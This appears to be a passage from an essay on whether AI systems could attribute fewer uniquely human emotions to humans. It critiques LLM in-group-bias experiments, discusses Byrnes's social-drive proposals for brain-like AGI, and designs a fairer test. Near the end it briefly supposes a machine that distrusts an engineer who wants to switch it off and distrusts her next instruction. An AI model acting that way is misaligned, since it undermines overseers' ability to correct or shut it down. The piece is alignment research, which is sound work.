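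The tables cannot be used to separate a motive to help the in-group from a motive to harm the out-group, because the in-group always gains as the out-group loses. The agents could not show that they cared about staying ahead by accepting fewer points for their own group, as Tajfel's boys could. Still, the bias was weakest where it harmed the out-group most, which looks more like helping the in-group than harming the out-group.

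The third table also exaggerates the bias. In column 7 the two recipients lose 2 points each, for a total of −4, whereas the points in column 1 or column 13 add up to 5. An agent that chose the largest total would have to pick one of the two ends, and even a slight preference for its own group would then make it choose column 1.

The instructions may also explain some of the favouritism. They described each agent as a pupil at a boarding school, with a name, an age and hobbies. One agent justified giving 19 points to its own side and −14 to the other by saying that it wanted to support a classmate. One might expect a schoolchild in a story to do this, and models are good at continuing stories. The model's training data probably also included accounts of Tajfel's experiments. According to the instructions, an agent's own final result depended on how others shared out their points, so agents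 may have favoured the in-group because its members might help them in return.

Agents also wrote notes after each round and kept them in memory, and their favouritism grew over time when all the recipients were agents. Wang and colleagues see this as a self-reinforcing division between groups. The agents may equally have been staying consistent with their earlier notes.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the bias disappeared because models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which restrains them when they recognise that they are dealing with people. This is plausible, but an agent playing a pupil in the boarding-school story has little reason to regard "humans" as a different kind of being, so describing the other group that way may have blurred the line between the groups. The word "humans" may also have made the task look like a test of fairness. To separate these explanations,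 the researchers would need to describe the agents as AI systems and add a condition in which the other group had some other description, such as teachers.

Wang and colleagues report that the bias could persist when agents were unsure whether the others were really human. They created this doubt by tampering with the agents' beliefs, so the result shows only that the restraint depends on what an agent believes.

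Testing 64 copies of one model is also not comparable to testing 64 people. Running more copies makes the result more certain for that model and those instructions, but provides little evidence about other models. Hu, Laurito, Wang and their respective colleagues all tested models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### What a test of emotions would need

None of the three experiments with language models included questions about what anyone feels, so their results on sharing out points and preferring certain texts are not evidence of infrahumanization. An agent that gives a member of the other group −14 points may still credit that member with as much remorse as anyone in its own group, and an agent that splits points equally with humans may credit them with less remorse than its own group.

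In a direct test, researchers would tell a model that it is an AI system and ask it how strongly typical humans and typical AI systems feel various emotions. The primary and secondary emotion words would have to match in pleasantness and kindness. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with different instructions, since a model told to play a schoolchild may answer differently from one told that it is a machine.

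The usual score could still mislead them. Suppose a model rates emotions from 1 to 7. It gives humans 6 for both kinds, and gives AI systems 2 for secondary emotions and 1 for primary ones, perhaps because it has read that machines can feel hope but not pain. With AI systems as the in-group, the score is

(2 − 6) − (1 − 6) = 1

The score is positive even though the model attributed far more of every emotion to humans, so here too the researchers would have to look at the two gaps separately.

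## Whether an artificial mind would infrahumanize humans

If people credit out-groups with less hope and remorse than their own group, an artificial mind that saw itself as separate from humans might judge humans the same way. This is an extrapolation, since Leyens and his co-workers wrote only about groups of people. The argument needs four premises:

1. The mind classes itself as something other than human.
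2. Classing itself apart is enough to make it infrahumanize.
3. The bias works the same way when the in-group is not human.
4. Attributing fewer secondary emotions to people reduces concern for them.

### Counting itself apart from humans

Demoulin and colleagues expect infrahumanization only in people who identify with their group. An AI system may call itself an AI system with as little attachment as a person reporting her blood group. Chat assistants do so largely because developers train or instruct them to, so their use of the label doesn't show that other AI systems matter to them.

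It is also unclear which group an artificial mind would treat as its in-group. A system that works in a hospital could side with AI systems in general, with copies of itself, or with the nurses and doctors it helps. In the last case, its in-group would be mostly human, and the argument would not apply.

Even a mind that sided with other machines might not infrahumanize. In experiments with minimal groups, people readily prefer their own group but do not reliably infrahumanize the other. But the division between humans and machines is far from arbitrary, and some evidence suggests that people infrahumanize when a division means something to them. The second premise is therefore more plausible for humans and machines than for two random groups of students, provided that the mind has whatever motives make people care about their groups.

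The agents that Wang and colleagues tested stopped favouring their own group when told the others were human, but this does not settle whether an artificial mind would infrahumanize humans either. Demoulin and colleagues point out that a group can be generous to others and still believe that its own essence is more human.

### The literal and the broad reading

In its literal sense, infrahumanization concerns emotions that people think only humans have. Humans are the standard for these emotions, so a machine could hardly deny that humans have them. To infrahumanize humans, it would have to attribute more remorse and nostalgia to AI systems than to humans, and so regard AI systems as more human than humans.

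A machine that had learned how people think about machines would probably credit humans with more emotions than itself, which is the opposite of infrahumanization. Vaes and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Loughnan and Haslam in which participants sorted words quickly. They associated artists with traits such as warmth and emotionality, and also with animals. They associated business people with traits such as civility and rationality, and also with automata. The prediction assumes that these associations reflect a view of machines as rational but short of feeling, and that the machine would adopt this view.

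The theory would also let an artificial mind infrahumanize humans, in the literal sense, in a second way, because Demoulin and colleagues say that a group can claim greater humanity through intelligence, language or emotions. A machine could rate humans as less intelligent than AI systems without contradicting itself. But if it did solve problems faster than people, the rating might be accurate.

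On a broader reading, infrahumanization is one case of a general habit in which every group treats its own distinctive traits as the higher ones. Humans call those traits "human" because they are human themselves. A machine might instead prize consistency or freedom from wishful thinking, and look down on people for lacking it, even while agreeing that people feel more remorse than any machine.

Some of the theory's evidence fits this reading. Demoulin and colleagues write that people may admit their group is lazier and less skilled, and still believe it has "some unique and deep superiority". What makes the group superior hardly seems to matter. Vaes and colleagues report that in Koval's 2012 studies, people judged both good and bad traits to be more uniquely human when the traits belonged to their in-group. So people seem to start from what their group is like and then decide that those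 traits are the human ones. A machine could do the same with its own traits.

However, everyone in these studies was human. Participants who took their group's traits to be the human ones were claiming a flattering category that they already belonged to. Lévi-Strauss's example is similar, since peoples who call themselves "humans" are claiming a title that their neighbours could claim too. Neither case shows what a group outside the category would do. It might invent a rival standard, or accept that it ranks lower.

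The broad reading also omits a step of the original argument, that people take their group's essence to be the human essence. It keeps the idea that they consider their group's essence superior. Without the omitted step, there is no reason to expect a larger gap for secondary emotions than for primary ones, which was the theory's distinctive prediction. The remaining claim, that groups think well of their own traits, is much the same as one already made in social identity theory, Tajfel's broader account of group loyalty. Demoulin and colleagues call infrahumanization theory much less encompassing than Tajfel's. The broad reading is therefore a new hypothesis. Their work gives it some support, but their results for emotions do not establish it.

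It isn't clear that a machine would believe it had an essence. Demoulin and colleagues class computers with tables, as things that people define by their use. A machine that had absorbed this view would think of AI systems as different kinds of tools, with no shared essence to be proud of. But people attribute essences to social groups, which humans also created, so a machine might make the same mistake about AI systems.

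To test the broad reading, researchers would have to avoid traits on which humans and machines really differ. They could invent a mental trait, tell a model at random that the trait is typical of AI systems or of humans, and ask how much the trait distinguishes higher minds from lower ones. If the model rated the same trait more highly when it supposedly belonged to AI systems, group membership would be shaping the model's standard for a higher mind. This would adapt Paladino and Vaes's experiment, in which people judged traits more human after learning that the traits were typical of their in-group.

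### A mind with human-like social drives

Whether an artificial mind would have this bias depends on how people build it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the organisation Astera, studies a hypothetical "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would learn in much the same way as the human brain. It would have a reward function, a piece of code that determines which events count as good or bad for the system. Byrnes compares this to innate human drives, such as the one that makes eating pleasant when we are hungry. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers giving such an AGI a modified version of the drives behind compassion and the wish for approval.

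He proposed a mechanism for these drives in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Certain sights and sounds, such as faces and voices, switch on a signal in the brain that means "I am thinking of another person". The brain then estimates how that person feels. If it classes the person as a friend, their pleasure is rewarding and their distress is unpleasant. If it classes the person as an enemy, the sign flips, and their distress becomes rewarding. The more important the person seems, the stronger the effect. Byrnes does not write this as an equation, but it amounts roughly to

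R = C × F × A × P

R is the reward, which is negative when the experience is unpleasant. C is 1 if the brain has registered a person and 0 otherwise. F is positive for friends and negative for enemies, A is how important the person seems, and P is how much pleasure the person seems to feel, with negative values for distress. Byrnes is confident that animals have innate ways of detecting their own species, but he calls his account of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

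Byrnes thinks that the two hostile drives this circuit produces, enjoying an enemy's suffering and wanting to provoke enemies, "can and should be omitted" from an AGI. The obvious way is to make F always positive. He isn't worried that such a system would fail to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims would give it a reason to.

According to an essay in Nautilus, love of the in-group and hatred of the out-group evolved together and share a biological basis, so eliminating the hatred could weaken the love. Even if this is true of humans, a shared evolutionary origin would not stop a programmer from including one without the other. Demoulin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that favouring the in-group and derogating the out-group are relatively independent, although they often occur together.

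In Byrnes's account, the brain works out what someone else feels by using connections it learned from its own feelings. A system that had never felt spite might therefore have trouble recognising it in others. He suggests that designers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the system to identify emotions.

The same reasoning applies to secondary emotions, though Byrnes does not make this point. A system that had never felt nostalgia or remorse might also fail to notice them in people. It would then attribute few secondary emotions to humans, even if it had no group loyalty. Its infrahumanization score could be zero, since it would miss the same emotions in other AI systems.

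Fixing F would not prevent infrahumanization either. The circuit determines how the system reacts to the feelings it perceives, whereas infrahumanization changes which feelings it perceives, and so affects P. Byrnes worries about a related failure, in which an AGI leaves humans outside its "moral circle" and is as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. To prevent this, he would tune its detectors to human faces and voices. That guards against outright dehumanization, where C is 0, but probably not against infrahumanization. A Canary Islander's brain presumably registers a mainlander as a person, yet islanders still attributed fewer secondary emotions to mainlanders.

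For an artificial mind to share the human bias, designers would have to reproduce at least three things: attachment to a group that excludes humans, a habit of explaining group differences by essences, and a motive to think one's own group superior. Copying the social drives would not supply the first. If the system's detectors respond to people and it wants people's approval, its social world will consist of humans. Byrnes notes that designers could choose whose approval it seeks, so they could avoid rewarding it for the approval of other AI systems. The second, explaining group differences by essences, is a way of thinking rather than a drive, and the system might learn it from people whatever its reward function.

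The motive to feel superior is harder to leave out, because Byrnes wants to keep something close to it. He thinks the desire for approval develops into pride in one's self-image, and that this pride makes people honest when nobody is watching. His preferred AGI, which he compares to a disagreeable nerd, would take pride in finding and sharing the truth. Such a system might come to regard truth-seeking as the mark of a higher mind and notice how often people prefer comfortable beliefs. This is again the broad reading, and it is an inference from his proposal, not one of the three failure modes he discusses at length. Pride alone would not be enough, since a person can be proud of her honesty without despising others.

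Removing spite would also leave a motive to underestimate suffering. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that sympathy makes other people's distress unpleasant, which gives people a reason to stop noticing it. They may look away, see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not quite a person, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Fixing F would block only the second response, changing how they see the sufferer. A sympathetic machine surrounded by grieving people might be relieved to conclude that their grief was shallow. This would look like infrahumanization but would come from sympathy, and it could affect the machine's view of any group that suffered a lot, including other machines.

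Researchers disagree about what would happen if designers copied no social drives. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy does not need a special evolved mechanism, because a system that learns what is good or bad for itself will respond to other people's emotions as if they were its own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, a machine's empathy might depend on how similar it thought people were to itself, so classing humans as a separate kind could weaken it. If Byrnes is right, the machine would lack empathy however it classed people. He expects a brain-like AGI without suitable drives to be callous towards them, and it could be callous even while knowing exactly how much remorse they feel.

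### Whether lower attribution would reduce concern

The evidence that infrahumanization makes people less helpful is mixed, and differences in how kind the emotions seem may explain much of the variation. For a machine with the circuit that Byrnes describes, the effect would depend on which emotions it missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's fear counts for −2 and her grief for −4, so that P is −6. A machine that registers only half of her secondary emotions, in this case grief, calculates −2 − 2 = −4 and sympathises less than it would if it registered them fully. If she instead feels fear at −2 and hope, another secondary emotion, at 3, P is 1. The same machine calculates −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so it treats her as suffering when on balance she is fine, and sympathises more than it should.

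A machine that overlooked grief and hope equally could therefore be wrong about people without caring less about them overall, and it would still respond fully to fear and pain. But if it thought people had few hopes of their own, it might see little reason to ask what they wanted before helping them. It might also distrust them. In a 2012 study by Wohl, Hornsey and Bennett, cited by Vaes and colleagues, an out-group's apology for a historical wrong was less effective when it expressed secondary emotions rather than primary ones. A machine that doubted human remorse might likewise not accept an apology, even if it sympathised with the person apologising.

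None of this amounts to moral exclusion, in which people treat a group as outside the rules of fairness. Demoulin and colleagues associate moral exclusion with intense conflict and distinguish it from infrahumanization. A tendency to attribute slightly less hope and remorse to humans is not enough reason to fear that machines will regard humans as expendable.

### A mind trained on human text

Language models learn from writing in which "we" usually means people, whether a family, a nation, a company or humanity. A model that simply continued such text would write as a member of a human group. It would reproduce human writers' biases about other humans and often repeat the common view that machines have no feelings. Such a model should therefore attribute far more secondary emotions to humans than to AI systems.

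To infrahumanize humans, a text-trained model would have to learn how people write about "us" and "them" and then put AI systems in the place of "us". It might do so when someone addresses it as an AI, because human writing includes many stories in which robots despise people as weak and irrational, and the model might continue in that style. It would not need any attachment to other machines, only the expectation that such a character talks this way. In that case, the bias could disappear as soon as the instructions described a different character.

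Designers cannot remove this pattern by fixing one number in a reward function, as Byrnes proposes for his circuit, because nobody wrote it into the code. They would have to change the model's training text or how the model learns to describe itself. Filtering hostile sentences out of training text did reduce favouritism in one small model, but a filter for infrahumanization would be harder to build. A sentence such as "They were too frightened to think about the future" attributes a primary emotion without hostility, so it looks harmless on its own. The bias would be in how often such sentences described one group rather than another.

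If Wang and colleagues are right that a learned norm restrains models' group bias when they deal with humans, the norm might restrain visible acts, such as sharing out points, without changing how the models describe people's inner lives.

### If the human effect is only preference

Critics such as Enock and Over argue that people merely attribute kind emotions to groups they like and unkind ones to groups they don't. If they are right, the difficulty with the literal reading disappears, because a group does not have to be human to prefer itself. A machine could attribute compassion and patience to AI systems and contempt, envy and spite to people, and so still credit humans with many secondary emotions, though unkind ones.

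That a machine might simply prefer its own kind is in some ways a better-supported worry. People favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, and some language-model agents have done so too. The agents' favouritism vanished when they accepted that the other group was human, but it could return when they doubted this. A machine that infrahumanized an engineer who wanted to switch it off might underestimate how much she agonised over the decision, whereas one that merely preferred its own kind might assume that she acted out of spite and distrust her next instruction.

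Byrnes's proposed remedy is better suited to this problem. In his account, people welcome someone's suffering because they class that person as an enemy, so a machine that always classed people as friends would have no drive to hurt those it thought spiteful. It might still believe they were spiteful, and a cautious machine could act on that belief without ill will. Some of these beliefs would be true, since people do feel contempt and envy, so researchers would need to separate bias from accurate observation.

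### A fair test

Brain-like AGI is hypothetical, so researchers can currently test only systems such as language models. A direct comparison between humans and AI systems would confuse bias with real differences, because a model's output that humans feel more fear than AI systems may be correct. A better test would have the same model rate only humans, and would vary what researchers tell the model about itself.

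In one condition, the instructions would address the model as an AI system. In the other, they would give it no identity. In both, the model would rate from 0 to 100 how strongly typical humans feel each emotion on a list. Humans are the same in both conditions, so a change in the ratings cannot reflect a real difference between humans and machines. With S and P now standing for the mean ratings of secondary and primary emotions, as in the infrahumanization score, the effect of the identity is

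(S_none − S_AI) − (P_none − P_AI)

Suppose that addressing the model as an AI lowers its rating of human secondary emotions from 80 to 72, and of primary emotions from 78 to 77. The effect is the difference between the two drops, 8 − 1 = 7, and nearly all of it comes from secondary emotions, as the literal reading predicts.

The words would again have to match in pleasantness and kindness, and the list would need both kind and unkind words of each type. Researchers could then use the pattern across the four types to tell the explanations apart. The table shows how ratings of humans should change under each explanation when researchers address the model as an AI.

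| Explanation | Kind secondary (e.g. compassion) | Unkind secondary (e.g. contempt) | Kind primary (e.g. happiness) | Unkind primary (e.g. anger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It infrahumanizes humans | lower | lower | no change | no change |
| It prefers AI systems to humans | lower | higher | lower | higher |
| It sees humans as less emotional | lower | lower | lower | lower |

Any instruction about identity might change a model's answers, so a third condition should assign it an unrelated identity, such as a librarian. The model should also rate dogs' emotions. If addressing it as an AI lowered its ratings for dogs as much as for humans, it would have become less likely to attribute emotions in general.

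Many chat assistants learn during training to identify as AI systems, so the condition without an identity is not completely neutral. Researchers could also test a version of the same model from before that training. Because developers train assistants to be polite about people, ratings alone might miss a bias. To look for one, researchers could ask for short stories about, for example, a person who loses a job, and count the emotions of each type that the model gives the character under each identity.
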